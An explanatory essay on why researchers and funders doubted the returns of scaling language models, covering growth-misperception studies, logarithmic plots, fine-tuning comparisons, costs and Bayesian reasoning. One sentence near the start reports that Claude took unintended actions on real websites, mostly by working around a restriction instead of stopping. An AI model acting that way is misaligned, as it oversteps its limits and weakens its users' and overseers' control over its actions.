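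Marcus claimed partial vindication in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), arguing that models improved when developers let them run code, which manipulates explicit symbols as he had recommended since 2018. The MATH scores show that tools did help, but the models write the programs themselves, and DeepSeek's model gained 55 points on AIME through training alone. Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up better. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

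Bender and Koller's argument now applies to fewer systems. They argued that a model trained only on the form of language could not learn meaning, but many leading models also train on images and on the results of running their own code. A supporter could say that developers added the kind of connection to the world that Bender and Koller considered necessary. The successes of these models therefore can't refute the original claim about text alone.

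## Why the returns were discounted

By 2026, most of what the scaling curves had suggested about loss and task performance had come true. Such curves had been public since 2017, so most doubters could have read them. Explanations for their doubt include poor numerical intuition and sound financial judgment. Several can be true at once, because doubters had different reasons, such as an executive's fear of the cost of training or a linguist's worries about meaning.

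### Small exponents and intuition about growth

Under OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, doubling the compute lowered the loss by only 3%. That looks trivial unless the reader works out the combined effect of many doublings, and psychologists have found that people are bad at judging compound growth.

In March 2020, while Switzerland's universities were closed because of COVID-19, Schonger and Sele asked 459 students about an imaginary epidemic that began with 974 cases (*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 2020). The students had to answer by intuition, without a calculator. Some read that cases grew by 26% a day, and others that cases doubled every three days, which is almost the same rate. Some estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and others estimated how long cases would take to reach 1 million.

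| Wording | Question | Right answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grows by 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | about 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | about 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| Grows by 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

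Knowing about the bias did not protect people from it. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) reports that 83% of the students in the first row expected most of the others to guess too low. Mathematical training may not help much either. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) cites earlier studies that found the bias even among more mathematically sophisticated people.

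Underestimating exponential growth is still a weak explanation for doubts about scaling. OpenAI described the growth in compute as a doubling time, and Ryan Carey asked how long the trend could last. Both used the forms that the students handled best, and they could also use calculators. Jérôme Pesenti and others who predicted that scaling would hit a wall did not underestimate exponential growth, because they projected the growth in costs forward to sums that they thought nobody could pay.

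Loss also falls instead of rising, and people judge falling series better. Under OpenAI's law, loss shrinks by about 11% a year if compute grows tenfold a year. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar showed Dutch students five yearly values of a shrinking quantity and asked some of them for the value five years later. The students still tended to underestimate the change, but by much less than people shown rising numbers in an earlier study, and the best quarter were about right. In a second experiment, which used graphs, falling curves had no advantage at the slowest rates, which most resemble a loss curve. Intuition may therefore have played some part in the discounting of returns.

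The closest evidence about experts comes from ecology. For *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018) surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America, who saw the same relationships on either ordinary or logarithmic axes. By the survey's overall measure, 93% interpreted the ordinary graphs correctly, but only 56% interpreted the logarithmic ones correctly. In *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!*, his account of the project, Duncan Menge adds that career stage made no difference and that confidence with logarithms was unrelated to understanding them. A journal had rejected an earlier version of the paper partly because a referee misread its logarithmic axes.

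OpenAI plotted its scaling laws on logarithmic axes. Misreading these could make someone too hopeful as easily as too doubtful. A nearly flat line can make progress look negligible, while a straight line can hide the fact that each step takes ten times the resources of the one before. Gwern Branwen, who thought the gains were large, also made a mistake with logarithms when comparing GPT-2's loss with GPT-3's. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) found that people extended straight lines precisely and with little bias. Skeptics and advocates mostly disagreed about whether the line would continue and how valuable the gains were.

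### What a lower loss was worth

A better-supported explanation is that a lower loss has no obvious use. In 1951 Claude Shannon published an estimate that the unpredictability of English was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, based on experiments in which people guessed the next letter of a text. By 1996 a program that only counted sequences of letters had reached 1.46. Ronan Collobert and colleagues asked in 2011, in a passage quoted in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, whether a model could learn grammar and "the nature of the world" from the 0.2 bits that separated people from such simple programs. Loss looked like a poor guide to understanding if a program with no grasp of meaning could come that close to people.

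Branwen's answer is an analogy with everyday actions. Almost everyone can pick up a mug of tea or walk down stairs, but people differ in how they handle rare and unfamiliar choices. One bad decision among millions can put someone in prison, yet it would barely change an average over all their decisions. The analogy is a good reason to think that small average gains can matter, but a laboratory can't use it to predict what the next reduction in loss will bring. According to Branwen, by December 2020 almost no researcher had been willing to say on the record which abilities models with 1, 10 or 100 trillion parameters would have, so a manager asked to fund one had little to put in a business case.

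Public interest in GPT-3 took off only when users showed it writing code, which fits this explanation. But the demonstrations also spread news of the model, so it's unclear from the timing how much of the interest came from seeing a use for it and how much from just hearing about it.

### Fine-tuning as the standard of comparison

People who built language systems already had a method that worked, fine-tuning, and nostalgebraist found few-shot prompting worse. By contrast, nostalgebraist thought the value of Google's BERT was clear from the paper that introduced it, because BERT was a better way to do what practitioners were already doing, and they adopted it quickly. The commenter dxu thought this comparison unfair because Google had designed BERT's training method to beat earlier ones, whereas OpenAI was testing how an existing method behaved at a larger scale.

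The comparison also depends on the number of tasks. Suppose that preparing data and fine-tuning a small model costs $5,000 per task (an invented figure). For a single task, a $5 million general model costs 1,000 times as much. For 1,000 tasks the two approaches cost the same, and beyond that the general model is cheaper to create, if its answers are good enough. Branwen argued similarly in 2020 that GPT-3's users got the equivalent of hundreds of specialized models for the price of one.

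GPT-3's answers often weren't good enough, so nostalgebraist's preference for fine-tuning was sound advice for someone with a task to finish that year. It was less useful for predicting what a larger model would do. Nostalgebraist gave the comparison with fine-tuning as a reason for doubt at the time. This is unusually direct evidence that the comparison caused doubt, but it comes from one practitioner.

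### Methods that look poor when small

Some methods are scale-dependent, meaning they help little or even do harm in small training runs but help more as compute grows. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense one at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A researcher limited to the smaller run would see a gain of 10%, which is easy to dismiss.

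In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for improvements whose benefit grows with scale. They measured compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute an old method needs than a new one to reach the same loss. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers replaced, with between about 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The transformer's gain was 7.9 at a fairly high loss and 29 at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach. When they extended the curves to the compute levels of 2017, the gain was about 77. Most of the later improvements they tested, by contrast, gave much the same small gain at every size.

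In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they trained small GPT-style models at two sizes. The methods they had classed as dependent on compute made the smaller models worse but had little net effect on the larger ones.

The best published evidence could have misled even a careful researcher. Hestness and colleagues reported in 2017 that better model designs shifted the curve of error against dataset size without making it steeper. They recommended comparing designs on small datasets, but they had not tested a transformer.

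Scale dependence explains little of the doubt about the transformer itself. Even in Gundlach and colleagues' small experiments, the transformer clearly outperformed the LSTMs, and by 2019 most leading language models used it. Scale dependence better explains why people missed particular abilities, such as few-shot arithmetic and written-out reasoning, which barely worked in small models. The size of the transformer's advantage is also uncertain, because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated far beyond their own runs and acknowledge that better settings for the LSTMs might narrow the gap.

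*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another reading of their result. Researchers may have developed methods that favor large runs because the field was scaling up compute. If compute had been fixed, they might have found methods that made better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. If so, the approaches that advocates of efficiency preferred may look weak today partly because they received so little funding.

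### Novelty, budgets and old promises

Branwen also blames the culture of research. In 2020 almost all the work on very large models came from OpenAI and other companies, and Branwen saw near-total disinterest among academics, along with some anger. An academic can build a reputation on a new method but has little to publish after training an old one at a larger size. The complaint that GPT-2 contained nothing new and OpenAI's success after its leaders stopped caring about novelty both fit this account. But Branwen offers no measurements, and the award for GPT-3's paper in December 2020 suggests that researchers could value a larger run once it had worked. A simpler reason universities stayed away is that they couldn't afford to train such large models.

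*The Scaling Hypothesis* gives several prices that show how much depends on the comparison.

| Project | Cost in the money of the time |
| --- | --- |
| Computer used to train AlexNet (2012) | about $1,500 |
| Final version of the chess computer Deep Blue (1997) | over $5 million |
| GPT-3's training run (2020) | about $5 million |
| Superconducting Super Collider, a US particle accelerator canceled in 1993 | $2 billion spent |
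| Large Hadron Collider, its European counterpart | over $9 billion |

A graduate student had trained AlexNet, the network that began the deep learning boom, on a computer with two graphics cards. Eight years later, GPT-3 cost more than 3,000 times as much as that computer. That sum was still small to a physicist or a large company. Academic budgets help explain why university researchers thought GPT-3 extravagant, but they can't explain Pesenti's doubts, since he worked at one of the richest companies in the world.

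A story that Branwen quotes from the physicist Edward Teller fits Pesenti better. In 1939 Niels Bohr said that nobody could separate enough uranium for an atomic bomb without turning the whole country into a factory. Years later at Los Alamos, where the bomb was being built, Bohr told Teller that this prediction had been right, because the Americans had turned the country into a factory. Pesenti was right that costs would climb steeply, but wrong about what companies would pay.

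Past disappointments gave people another reason for caution. AI researchers had been promising human-level machines since the 1950s, and the failures had helped bring on the AI winters. How much this history should have counted depends on the comparison. Nearly all promises of general intelligence had failed, but Richard Sutton could list a string of successes among cases in which a general method received far more computation. Many researchers in the 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues also greatly overestimated how many of their peers believed in the strong view, which may have made pushing back seem more urgent.

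### How little the curve could settle

None of these explanations requires the doubters to have reasoned badly. A straight line tells a reader surprisingly little about where it will end.

Suppose there are two possibilities. Either the loss stays on its line for the next hundredfold increase in compute ("continues"), or it leaves the line somewhere in that range ("bends"). Bayes' rule gives the effect of new data on the odds between them:

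new odds = old odds × P(data if it continues) / P(data if it bends)

A straight line up to GPT-3 is likely whether the curve later bends or continues. A curve that is about to bend might already have begun to flatten, so suppose the chance of seeing no flattening is 80% if it bends and 100% if it continues. The likelihood ratio in favor of continuation is then only 1.25. If someone trained a larger model and the line still looked straight, that would be much stronger evidence. With a 5% chance that noise would hide a bend, the ratio would be 20.

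| Probability that the curve continues | Skeptic | Undecided reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before seeing any data | 10% | 50% |
| After a straight line up to GPT-3 | 12% | 56% |
| After a straight line through the next hundredfold | 74% | 96% |

An advocate could reply that such a long run of success must count for more. By the time of GPT-3, the line had held over about ten factors of ten in compute, or five steps of a hundredfold each. If every step has the same unknown chance of success, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of another success after n in a row at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which here is 6/7, or 86%. But OpenAI's researchers had reported that their laws for data and compute contradicted each other at about three times GPT-3's compute, which was a specific reason to think the next step was different.

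Investors also needed more than a continuing curve. Someone might have given an 80% chance that loss would keep falling as predicted, a 50% chance that useful abilities would follow, and a 25% chance that the company could profit from them, which multiply to a 10% chance of profit. Even Dario Amodei recalls giving scaling only about a 50% chance in 2019, so a well-informed outsider could reasonably have given it a much lower one.

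### When a doubtful test is worth paying for

A 10% chance of success is not in itself a reason to refuse a test. Ignoring risk, a test pays if

chance of success × value of success > cost

If a $5 million training run has a 10% chance of success, success has to be worth more than $50 million to the funder to justify the cost. If the whole project costs $49 million, as Ben Cottier estimated for all of GPT-3's compute, the threshold is $490 million. Both sums are small compared with the revenue that language models now earn, but in 2020 funders could only guess what success would be worth.

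The value also depends on who is paying. In this invented example, three organizations all believe that a $5 million run has a 10% chance of success.

| Who pays | Gain from success | Expected gain | Expected gain minus cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Startup | $1 billion | $100 million | +$95 million |
| Large company that could copy a rival | $40 million | $4 million | −$1 million |
| University | $10 million | $1 million | −$4 million |

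The startup could build its whole business on the result. The university can't sell the model, so it would gain mostly papers, reputation and future grants. The large company might earn more from language models than the startup could, but if it can wait and copy a rival, testing first gains it only a head start. Once a rival succeeds, much of the uncertainty disappears. Branwen quotes a passage about the atomic bomb in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is "already some 50% of his way" there.

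Different assumptions can reverse the large company's decision. If a head start were worth $400 million instead of $40 million, it should run the test too. If a chatbot might embarrass the company or draw customers away from its search engine, the gain would be smaller. This weakens Branwen's inference that Google and DeepMind built nothing like GPT-3 because they did not believe in scaling, since they could have held the same beliefs as OpenAI and still preferred to wait.

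The calculation leaves out the risk of ruin. A startup with only $5 million might sensibly refuse a bet that a richer one would take. The calculation also includes only the payer's gains, so it omits both the harms to other people that Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru described and the benefits a company can't charge for.

Doubt was, however, a good reason to test in stages. A laboratory could train a series of small models, check whether the trend held, and pay for a larger one only if it did. Baidu and OpenAI had both shown how to do this, so an organization that could not justify spending $5 million at once could have started with much less.

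### Hindsight and selection

People tend to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. In 2020 this could make GPT-3 look unimpressive. dxu asked what nostalgebraist would have predicted from experience about a 175-billion-parameter model before one existed, and suggested that without a clear answer, calling the results unsurprising was "hindsight bias". In 2026 the same tendency makes the doubters look foolish because what they missed now seems obvious.

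The surviving quotations can't show how often skeptics are mistaken. *The Scaling Hypothesis* compares AI's critics to a 1940 Scientific American article, "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen", which reassured readers about the atomic bomb five years before the first one exploded. People remember that article because it was wrong, and they rarely quote reassuring articles about dangers that never arrived. Likewise, people still quote Pesenti's remark that no experiment would cost nine figures, but few repeat what he said in the same answer about the benefits of scaling up.

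Extrapolations that worked are also easier to remember than those that failed. Branwen's other example comes from genetics, where a few people correctly predicted that much larger studies would let researchers forecast traits from DNA. But computer chip clock speeds rose steadily for decades, then nearly stopped rising in the mid-2000s.

The same caution applies to the people who were right, since some may have been right by chance. If 100 researchers are split evenly among 20 approaches and one approach succeeds, five people will look prescient even if everyone chose at random. Other approaches to AI had confident believers too. Japan's Fifth Generation project, begun in 1982, bet on computers built for logical reasoning, and Cyc, begun in 1984, bet on writing down common sense by hand. Neither led to general intelligence. Not all of OpenAI's bets on scale lasted, either. Branwen's examples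 of the scaling hypothesis include Dactyl, OpenAI's system for controlling a robot hand, but the company had disbanded its robotics team by mid-2021.

A dated forecast that could have failed is better evidence of foresight. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that affordable computers would match the brains of animals between lizards and mice in the 2010s and rival human brains in the 2020s. Branwen thinks this forecast has largely proved correct. But it was about computing power, and someone could accept it and still doubt that anyone would know how to use that power. Branwen was such a skeptic in 2004, because nobody then had a general algorithm that would keep improving with more computation.
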